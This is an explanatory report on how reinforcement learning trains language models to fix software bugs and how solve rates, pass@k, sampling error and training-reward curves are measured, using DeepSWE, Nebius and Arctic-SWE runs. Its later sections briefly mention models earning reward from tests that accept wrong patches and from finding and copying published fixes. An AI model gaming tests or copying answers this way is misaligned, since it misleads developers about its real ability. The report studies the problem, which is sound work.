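# Measuring reinforcement-learning progress on software engineering tasks: solve rates, plateaus and longer reasoning

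## How reinforcement learning trains a model to fix software

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program attempts a task, an automatic scorer grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since early 2025, developers of large language models have applied this method to software engineering. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and billions of numerical weights determine which token comes next. During this training, the model works on real bugs in real code, usually with access to a command line, and the reward usually depends on whether the repaired code passes a set of tests. Developers track a training run by plotting the share of tasks the model solves, and often the length of its reasoning, against the amount of training.

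### One bug, from issue to reward

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one of its tasks. The task concerns DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry, which stores a large dataset in pieces. A user made a dataset of ten rows, removed the first row and wrote the shortened piece back, but the function that reports the dataset's size still returned ten. The user posted an issue (a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub) with a few lines of code that reproduce the fault, and correctly guessed that the fix would be simple. The patch in the task's record adds one line, which sets a flag each time the library rewrites a piece.

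The task contains a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, the text of the issue, the real patch (called the gold patch) and a test. The test repeats the user's steps and checks for nine rows. It is the task's only fail-to-pass test, meaning one that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Many tasks also list tests that already passed before the fix and must still pass after it, to check that the repair doesn't break something else. The DeepChem task lists none. The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the gold patch or the test.

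Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated container with its own copy of the repository, so a bad command cannot damage anything outside it. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools, runs its commands in the sandbox and enforces its limits. In the harness of Golubev and colleagues, the model can use ordinary shell commands and special commands for searching, opening and editing files. A command named "submit" ends the attempt. In each exchange, called a turn, the model writes some free-form reasoning and exactly one command, and the harness replies with the command's output.

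A successful attempt at the DeepChem bug might go like this. The model copies the user's example into a script, runs it and gets ten. It searches the source file for the function that writes a piece, reads that function and the one that reports the size, and adds the missing line. It runs the script again, gets nine, deletes the script and submits. That would take perhaps ten turns. Long tasks often take tens or hundreds, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, a post from Cognition, which trains its own coding models. Developers therefore limit the length of attempts. Golubev and colleagues stopped them after 40 turns in the first stage of training and after 80 in the second, while *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 turns and 131,072 tokens. One complete attempt, from the issue to the submitted patch, is called a rollout.

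After the model submits its changes, a separate process runs the tests on the patched code. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not, with no partial reward for finding the right file or reproducing the bug. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because a program can check it without the judgment of a person or a second model. A wrong patch receives the same reward as no patch, so Golubev and colleagues point out that their model learns to submit something "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. Some developers add reward terms for coding style or brevity, but the test result remains the main component.

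Finding tests fit for this purpose takes a lot of filtering. A test that gives different results on the same code would reward luck, so Golubev and colleagues ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. They also removed tasks whose tests require a name that the model could only guess, and tasks with very large patches. They kept 7,249 of 21,336 tasks. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 candidates from three public collections. They first checked that each task's tests ran, failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch, which ruled out 3,238 tasks. Tests that meet these conditions may still accept a wrong patch, so a language model then checked whether each remaining task's issue, tests and gold patch agreed. That left 7,500 tasks.

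### How a group of rollouts changes the weights

A reward of 1 doesn't show whether the rollout was a good attempt or the task was easy. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, addresses this by training a second component, a critic, to estimate how much better an action is than expected. Most of the work on software tasks uses some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic and takes less compute. Golubev and colleagues trace GRPO to a 2024 paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues. In GRPO, the model makes several rollouts on the same task, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group's average.

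The comparison yields a number for each rollout, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. In a group of eight rollouts where two pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the two successful rollouts more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Other results for a group of eight are as follows.

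| Successes among eight | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

The update strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. The groups in the first and last rows have no effect on the weights. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. This is true of a failed group even if one rollout came within a character of the right fix while another never found the right file. Golubev and colleagues drop such rollouts before the update, but generating them has already used computing time, which is why developers care so much about having tasks that the model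 solves only some of the time.

The method also assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, often many thousands of them. If the model wasted five turns on the wrong file before it fixed DeepChem, the update reinforces those turns as much as the edit that solved the problem. This should average out over many groups, since detours also occur in failed rollouts and decisive edits mostly do not. Still, Golubev and colleagues count the shared advantage among the basic difficulties of the field, because it makes each update noisy.

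To keep one noisy batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm limits how far it pushes each token's probability. In the first stage of the run, the limits were 30% up and 20% down, relative to the probability when the model produced the token. If that probability was 10%, the algorithm stops pushing it up at 13% in a successful rollout and stops pushing it down at 8% in a failed one.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, left out the division by the standard deviation when it trained its coding model Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains that the division magnifies tiny differences in reward when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, but a small deduction for style leaves one with a reward of 0.99 and the other seven with 1.00. With the division, the rollout with 0.99 gets an advantage of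 about −2.65, the same as a single failure among seven successes would get. Without it, the advantage is about −0.009. So a group of all successes is only guaranteed to leave the weights unchanged when the reward is purely 1 or 0. Once the reward has other terms, a group of eight correct patches does move the weights, though not towards correctness.

### Steps, checkpoints and older weights

A training step is one update of the model's weights from a batch of rollouts, and the horizontal axis of a training curve usually counts these steps. The number of rollouts per step varies widely between runs. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems, or 512 per step. Liu and colleagues, in their longest runs, used eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks, or 128 per step. By step 200, the first run has used about 102,000 rollouts and the second about 26,000.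 Golubev and colleagues instead plot their curves against rounds of rollouts, each of which is used for two to eight updates.

During training, developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and test it on tasks that are not part of the training. Testing on every task is slow, so Golubev and colleagues used a random sample of 50 problems for tests during training and reserved the complete set for the main results.

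In the simplest arrangement, training waits until every rollout in the batch has finished, so its speed depends on the slowest one. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the weights, so each update uses rollouts from slightly older weights.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, explains that training uses rollouts from older weights because waiting for long rollouts to finish causes severe idle time on the processors. The age of these rollouts varies. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average token comes from weights five versions behind the current ones. Liu and colleagues discard any rollout more than a set number of versions old, four in one of their runs. At Cursor, the machines can load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so the model may begin a task under one version and finish it under another.

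The age matters because the update compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability when the model produced it. If the second probability is wrong, the correction is wrong too. Golubev and colleagues had this problem even in synchronous training, when a mid-run software upgrade switched on filters that excluded unlikely tokens. Their scores improved at first, fell after five to ten more rounds, and recovered only once the team turned the filters off.

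### The two common sets of tasks

Most of the scores that developers quote come from two public collections. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 hand-checked tasks from SWE-bench, a larger collection of GitHub issues. The tasks have the same form as the DeepChem one, and many come from a few Python projects. In the random sample of 50 that Golubev and colleagues list, 24 come from the web framework Django. The gold patches are short, with a median of seven to ten changed lines for Verified and a related multilingual set, according to the Cursor Research Team.

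SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, in Python and other languages, and they are harder. The same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 47.4% of Verified and 25.0% of the first version of Pro before Liu and colleagues trained it. Both sets serve for measuring and not for training, and careful teams take steps to keep them apart from the training data; Wei and colleagues excluded every repository that SWE-bench draws on. (OpenAI has suspended its reporting of Verified scores, having found evidence that leading models could reproduce gold patches from memory.)

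### From matching the patch to running the tests

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published SWE-RL in February 2025 and describe it as the first approach to scale reinforcement learning for real software engineering. Their reward used a standard Python text-comparison function to score how closely the model's patch resembled the gold patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. This measure is crude, but it let them train without running tests, which would have required a working installation of every repository. Such an installation takes a lot of resources to set up and often does not exist. Without that requirement, they could draw on a pool of about 11 million code changes from GitHub. The model received the full text of the relevant files and wrote its edits in a single response.

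Similarity is a poor stand-in for correctness, as the DeepChem fix shows. The missing line sets a flag to true. A patch that set it to false would match the gold patch almost character for character and get nearly full reward, but presumably leave the bug in place. A correct repair in different words would score much lower. The training still helped, and the resulting model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (parameters are the weights), reached 41.0% on Verified. The score would be lower with a single attempt, because the model wrote 500 candidate patches for each issue and a ranking procedure picked the best one to be scored, with the help of tests the model had also written.

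Within months, researchers were training models over many turns with tests that actually ran. In July 2025 Together AI presented DeepSWE, an agent built by training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks with reinforcement learning alone. Golubev and colleagues list its score on Verified as 23.0% before the training and 42.2% after. The model they trained themselves, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, started at 11%, largely because it kept writing commands in a form that the harness could not read. A model that rarely succeeds mostly produces groups of attempts that all score zero, so before reinforcement learning they ran it ten times on each task and trained it to imitate the 6,548 rollouts that passed. This raised its score to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%, measured with one attempt per task.

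In 2026 the models got much larger. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes how Cursor first trained the model on more code and then used reinforcement learning in a close copy of the environment that customers use. In August, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) described training a coding agent from a model of almost three trillion parameters. The supply of tasks also grew, to more than 10,000 real software environments for GLM-5.

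The model does not have to be large, though. Liu and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, from 47.4% to 65.0% on nearly all of Verified. That is far above what Golubev and colleagues had reached a year earlier with a model eighteen times as large. Training does not explain all of that difference, because the small model was already 36 points ahead before either team began training, and its lead had narrowed to 26 points by the end.

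## What a solve rate counts and how precisely it is known

A solve rate is the share of attempts, averaged over a set of tasks, that the scorer accepts. If a set has N tasks and the model makes n attempts at each, and c₁ of the attempts at task 1 succeed, c₂ of those at task 2 and so on, then

solve rate = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_N/n) / N

With one attempt per task, the solve rate is the number of solved tasks divided by N, the number of tasks. The fraction of attempts that solve a task estimates the model's chance of solving it on any one attempt, which nobody observes directly. The solve rate estimates pass@1, the average of these chances over the set.

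A complete statement of a solve rate gives the tasks, the number of attempts at each, the scorer, the harness, the length cap (the limit on tokens or turns at which a rollout is cut off) and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the solve rate even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Same weights, different scores

A model's solve rate can differ greatly between harnesses. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of four set-ups. One of them, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter coding model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. Some of that gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

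Sampling settings determine how the model picks each token from the probabilities it computes. The main setting is temperature: at 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. DeepSWE-Preview, the agent that Together AI and its partners trained from Qwen3-32B, solved 34.4% in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature of 1.0 and 19.2% at 0. Devstral-2's solve rate barely changed (63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, in nano-agent), so no standard correction can convert a solve rate at one temperature into the rate at another.

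Length caps had a smaller effect in the one test that Together AI published. *DeepSWE* (2025) gives scores for DeepSWE-Preview with limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The score rose with the limit, but raising the limit beyond 32,000 tokens added at most two percentage points.

Scoring also varies, even when it relies on tests. During training, Together AI ran a selection of each task's tests and gave them five minutes to finish, whereas the official SWE-bench procedure allows thirty. A correct patch with slow tests would therefore fail in training but pass in the final evaluation. The computers that run the tests also affect scores, as Anthropic examined in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with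 six different allowances of computing resources. Scores were six points higher with the most generous allowance than with the tightest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

The set of tasks can also vary between evaluations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but on the full set it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

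A solve rate depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. Together AI's post on DeepSWE-Preview reports a pass@1 of 42.2% and also a solve rate of 59%. For the higher figure, the team let the agent make 16 attempts at each task, then used other models and tests written by a model to choose which patch to submit. Both figures are legitimate, but only pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds.

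### pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. One could estimate it by making k attempts at each task and counting the tasks with a success, but that wastes information if more attempts are available. The usual method is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

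where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two succeed. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist only of failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proves that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A simpler calculation, which uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to get 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67, is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the five draws may repeat a failure and include fewer than five different attempts.

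Applying the shortcut to the average over all tasks is a worse mistake. If DeepSWE-Preview had a 42.2% chance on every task, 16 attempts would solve 99.98% of them. Together AI measured a pass@16 of only 71.0%, because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others never.

Two imaginary models show how much it can hide. One of them, the consistent model, always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The other, the coin-flip model, has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the consistent model still solves 50%, while the coin-flip model solves 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Real agents lie in between. In R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-Preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. (Researchers also use pass@k to argue about whether training gives a model new abilities,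 which is a separate matter.)

### Sampling error

A measured solve rate depends partly on luck. The same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the task set may happen to be easier or harder than another equally good set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two sources of luck prediction noise and data noise. The consistent model has only data noise, because a second run on the same tasks would give the same score. Every task is equally hard for the coin-flip model, so it has only prediction noise.

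With one attempt per task, the two kinds together give a simple formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

If a model solves a fraction p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its solve rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% on 100 tasks, this is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For a rise from 50% to 60%, with 100 tasks in each measurement, this standard error is about 7 points.

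| Tasks | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 60% | Standard error of the difference | The rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 6.9 points | 9.9 points | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.9 points | 7.0 points | 1.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 |

Researchers conventionally call a difference real only if it is at least about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, about 15% of the time on 100 tasks but less than 0.2% of the time on 500 tasks.

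More attempts per task reduce the prediction noise but not the data noise. Miller works out a case where the tasks' chances of being solved are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On 500 such tasks, with a solve rate of 50%, four attempts per task would reduce the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 1.6, and a thousand would reduce it only to 1.3.

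Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the prediction noise, and Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour that one wants to measure. Tiny rounding differences in parallel computation can still change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in Django iterable. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new method where it broke the syntax, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Depending on the set-up, the highest and lowest solve rates among ten repeated runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

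Their standard deviation from run to run had a median of 1.5 points. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs nine complete runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement. These counts account only for prediction noise, so even 36 runs cannot show that the improvement would hold on other tasks.

Comparing two checkpoints of one model task by task (a paired comparison) usually gives a more precise estimate of their difference from the same rollouts, because they tend to solve many of the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both checkpoints solve 45, neither solves 35, only the older one solves 5, and only the newer one solves 15. The solve rates are 50% and 60%, as before. But the 80 tasks where the checkpoints agree contribute nothing to the difference, and its standard error falls from 7.0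 points to 4.4. The same ten-point rise is now 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.4.

Wang tried both remedies on two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and whose curves on Verified looked clearly separate. An unpaired comparison found no meaningful difference between them. Pairing put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints put it at 3.5. Wang also notes that the wobble in such curves shows only the prediction noise, not the data noise, because every checkpoint is tested on the same tasks. A perfectly smooth curve could still be high because of a lucky choice of tasks. In this example, the data noise in the difference was only about a sixth of the prediction noise, so judging the curves by eye gave the right answer.

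All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, which fits Verified poorly because so many of its tasks come from Django. A model that learns how Django is organised may improve on dozens of tasks at once. Miller shows that related questions can make the true standard error more than three times the naive one, though that example comes from reading comprehension, where many questions share a passage. The ratio for Verified could well be smaller.

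### Picking the best checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers want to release the one with the highest score. That score is biased upwards, because the highest of several noisy measurements probably benefited from luck. The ten runs of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. If these had been ten checkpoints from a training run, a developer could have reported a gain of 2.5 points over the average even though the model had not changed.

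This is about what theory predicts. The highest of ten measurements with normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.3 points when the standard deviation is 1.5. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of attempts averaged into each score. It can be large on a small task set. A single run on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of around five points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look seven or eight points better than it is.

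The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of measurements and report its score from a new set. Rerunning the same tasks removes the bias from lucky attempts, but different tasks are needed to remove the bias from choosing a checkpoint that happens to suit the original ones.

### DeepSWE-Preview

Two agents from 2025 have unusually well documented curves. Their absolute scores are outdated, since the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than both even before Liu and colleagues trained it, and OpenAI no longer considers Verified a meaningful measure. The curves are still useful examples of how developers measure a training run.

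Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview for six days on 64 graphics processors, after removing tasks from repositories that also appear in Verified. Each training step used eight rollouts on each of 64 tasks, so the 200 steps took about 102,000 rollouts and covered the 4,500 tasks a little under three times. The solve rate rose from 23% to 42% over those steps. The final score is an average over 16 runs, with each attempt capped at 64,000 tokens and 100 agent steps.

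Sampling error cannot explain a rise of 19 points on 500 tasks. The rise would be more than six standard errors even with a single attempt per task and without pairing results by task. The intermediate solve rates on the chart are harder to judge, because Together AI does not say how many attempts each one is based on. Together AI also calls the test set "SWE-Bench-Hard" in one sentence of the chart's caption and SWE-bench Verified in the next.

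The set-up is a greater source of doubt. Bjarnason and colleagues tested both the original Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, so the gain from training can be recomputed under four other conditions.

| Measurement | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, R2E-Gym | 23% | 42.2% | +19 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, R2E-Gym, recommended temperatures | 23.9% | 34.4% | +10.5 |
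| Bjarnason and colleagues, nano-agent, recommended temperatures | 16.4% | 31.4% | +15.0 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, nano-agent, temperature 0 | 16.4% | 20.4% | +4.0 |

The starting scores in R2E-Gym are almost identical, but the final scores differ by eight points, even though the harness, temperature and length cap were nominally the same. This difference is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, and its cause is unclear. Nobody had trained the model in nano-agent, so its gain there is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of one harness. At temperature 0, however, most of the gain disappears, and in R2E-Gym the trained model does worse than the original. The 19-point gain from reinforcement learning therefore applies to one combination of weights and settings. It is safer to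 say that the training added 10 to 19 points at the recommended temperatures.

### The Nebius agent

Golubev and his colleagues, most of them at Nebius AI, trained their agent in three stages, fine-tuning followed by two stages of reinforcement learning, and measured each one with ten runs on all of Verified. The first reinforcement-learning stage used a context window of 65,000 tokens and 300 tasks per round, with ten rollouts per task. When the score levelled off at about 32%, the team started the second. They doubled the context window and the limit on turns, cut the pool of tasks from 7,249 to 2,028 by removing those the model solved reliably or had never solved, and used 100 tasks per round. The two reinforcement-learning stages together lasted a little over 100 rounds.

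| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

With exactly ten runs, pass@10 is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. It rose by 27 points over all of training, almost exactly as much as pass@1.

The published training curves for pass@1 and pass@10 come from Verified-50, a random subset of 50 tasks, with ten runs at each measurement. Golubev and colleagues report a standard error of 0.5 points for the final 39.0%, which reflects repeated runs on the full set. On a tenth of the tasks, the same noise would be about 1.6 points, so the pass@1 curve can show a five-point change between two checkpoints on those 50 tasks, but probably not a two-point change. The level of the curve is much less certain,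 because the choice of 50 tasks adds an error of roughly five points that more runs would not reduce. This may be why the first stage levelled off at 32% but scored 35.7% on the full set. The pass@10 curve moves in jumps of two points, one for each task, and its standard error as an estimate for other tasks is around seven points.

The last step in the table, from 35.7% to 39.0%, is well outside the variation between repeated runs. But some of the 3.3 points may come from a longer context window, because Golubev and colleagues tested the first-stage model with the 65,000-token window it was trained with and the final model with 131,000 tokens. They also tested both models on newer tasks from SWE-rebench, the collection that supplied their training data, using months they had kept out of training. Between the first-stage model and the final one, the score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May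 tasks and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the June tasks. Each month has only about 40 tasks, so three points would be little more than one task, and these sets are too small to confirm the second-stage gain or rule it out. The gain from training as a whole is clear even on these small sets, since the original model solved less than 15% in both months.

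## Why training reward and held-out solve rate come apart

A training run produces two curves. The training reward is the average score of the rollouts used for training at each step, on that step's tasks. It needs no extra rollouts, so developers get a new point at every step. The held-out solve rate is the solve rate on tasks never used for training, measured at saved checkpoints. Each point takes extra rollouts, often thousands, so developers measure it only occasionally.

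If the model is getting better at fixing software, training reward and held-out solve rate should both rise. They diverge for four common reasons. Developers change the mix of training tasks during the run, so the rewards at steps 100 and 400 are averages over different tasks. The model gets worse at tasks it no longer trains on. Some tests accept patches that do not fix the bug. And sometimes the model finds the published fix and copies it.

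### The Arctic-SWE runs

All four appear in Arctic-SWE, a project that the data company Snowflake and three universities released in October 2026. Liu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B, on a single machine with eight graphics processors, two of which updated the weights while the other six generated rollouts. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and each checkpoint later made four attempts at each of 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The evaluation left out the other 17 tasks because nine have tests that need the internet, which the sandboxes block, and eight have other defects.

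| Model | Verified (483 tasks) | Pro, first version | Pro, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| 4B after training | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| 9B before training | 56.2% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| 9B after training | 65.7% | 39.6% | 70.2% |

The Verified scores after training are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same tasks to choose both the checkpoint and the best of three sampling settings for it. The gains are also large on SWE-bench Pro, which the team did not use for either choice. The 9B model in the table was trained on 12,389 tasks and the 4B on 7,500, so the table does not isolate the effect of model size.

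The table also leaves out the 4B model's later decline. With one fixed sampling setting, its score on Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell to 55.6% by step 450. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this 8.6-point fall, even if the peak was somewhat lucky, because each score has a standard error of at most 2.3 points and both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. Over the same 200 steps, the team's reported training reward went from 0.636 to 0.614.

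### A changing mix of tasks

In these runs, a task leaves training permanently the first time all eight rollouts in a group solve it. This saves rollouts that would not change the weights, but it also removes the easiest tasks first. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 60 a quarter of the time. Its mean reward is 0.55. Once the 40 easy tasks leave training, the mean reward falls to 0.25, even though the model is as good as before.

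To correct for this, Liu and colleagues report an adjusted reward that counts every retired task as solved:

adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) × r) / D

D is the number of tasks at the start, m is the number retired so far, and r is the mean reward on the tasks still in training. In the example with 100 tasks, the adjusted reward correctly stays at 0.55 after the 40 tasks are retired. In the real 4B run, the two ways of averaging gave very different results.

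| | Step 250 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks retired | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Mean reward on tasks still in training | 0.437 | 0.258 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.636 | 0.614 |
| Held-out solve rate | 64.2% | 55.6% |

The plain mean fell by 41%, the adjusted reward by 3% and the held-out solve rate by 13%. A developer watching only the plain mean would have thought the run was collapsing, and one watching only the adjusted reward would have thought it was fine.

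The mix can also get harder because the developer adds harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, reports that the model began to get most of its training problems right during reinforcement learning, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the run went on. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In a run like that, training reward can stay flat while the model keeps improving.

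Two developers with identical runs could draw different training-reward curves if one takes the average before dropping groups of rollouts whose rewards are all equal and the other takes it after. In an Arctic-SWE run on the R2E-Gym tasks alone, 35.0% of the rollouts in the first 127 steps belonged to groups that failed completely and 16.6% to groups that succeeded completely. If the remaining groups averaged 0.5, the average would be 0.41 over all rollouts but 0.50 over the rollouts that changed the weights. The second average can also stay near 0.5 for a long time as the model improves, because it excludes tasks once the model solves them every time.

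### Forgetting retired tasks

The adjusted reward is accurate only if the model can still solve every retired task. Liu and colleagues considered two reasons it might not. First, some tasks might have been retired through luck. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row, and at 90% the chance is 43%. Second, the model might have mastered the tasks and then lost the skill, since no later update works to preserve it. Luck would leave scores on the retired tasks well below 1 at every check, while forgetting would let them start near 1 and fall later.

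The team tested the 4B model on 900 tasks it had retired by step 350, 300 from each of the three source collections. The model made four attempts at each task with its weights frozen. Mean reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to about 0.85 at step 500, and the drop was almost the same in all three collections. The share of R2E-Gym tasks that the model solved in all four attempts fell from 87% to 69%. This suggests that retiring the tasks was mostly justified, but that the model later lost some of its ability to solve them.

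A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to explain why the training reward did not decline. If retired tasks count as 0.95 at step 250 and 0.85 at step 450, instead of 1 at both, the adjusted reward falls from 0.62 to 0.54. This 12% fall is close to the 13% fall on the held-out tasks. The calculation is rough because the two re-scorings took place at steps 350 and 500 rather than 250 and 450.

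Some of the reward the model lost was due to malformed commands and cut-off responses, not to weaker bug fixing. In training, either one ends the rollout with a reward of −1, and the re-scoring followed the same rule. On the R2E-Gym tasks, these endings rose from 3 in 1,200 rollouts to 28. Each can lower the total reward by at most 2, when a −1 replaces a 1, so the 25 extra endings could account for up to 0.04 of the 0.10 drop in average reward. In the held-out tests, the harness returns an explanation of a malformed command and lets the model continue, so the same mistake would do less harm there.

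A 9B model trained on the same 7,500 tasks with the same settings forgot almost nothing. By step 350 it had retired 41% of the tasks, compared with 44% for the 4B model, and the two sets were largely the same. Between steps 350 and 500, its mean reward on retired tasks changed by at most 0.013 in any collection. Liu and colleagues suspect that the 4B model lacks the capacity to retain a growing number of mastered tasks while it learns the harder ones. That is plausible, but it rests on one run of each size. The comparison also doesn't show that forgetting caused the fall on Verified, since a more general deterioration could have caused both. Forgetting may also happen only late in a run. When the team replayed 988 retired tasks at step 250 of another run, accuracy was no lower on tasks that had been retired longer.

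Models also forget tasks that developers never retire. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints on a set of validation problems. It defines the learning rate as the share of problems that only the later checkpoint solves, and the forgetting rate as the share that only the earlier one solves. The change in solve rate is the learning rate minus the forgetting rate. Early in training the model learns more than it forgets, but forgetting gradually catches up, and the solve rate stagnates even though the model is still solving new problems.

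Chance inflates the measured rates of both learning and forgetting. If two identical copies of a model each attempt every task once, with a 50% chance of success, the second copy will appear to have learned about 25% of the tasks and forgotten another 25%. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) uses several rollouts per task to estimate how well the model has mastered it. This also reveals partial losses, such as a drop from eight successes in eight attempts to five. The paper's method returns to mastered tasks as training continues and repairs performance on those where it has fallen.

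### Tests that accept wrong patches

Tests can assign the wrong reward, though this report has so far treated a reward of 1 as meaning that the bug was repaired. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes false positives, where an incorrect patch passes the tests, from false negatives, where a correct patch fails them. Both send training in the wrong direction, but only false positives can make a model look better than it is.

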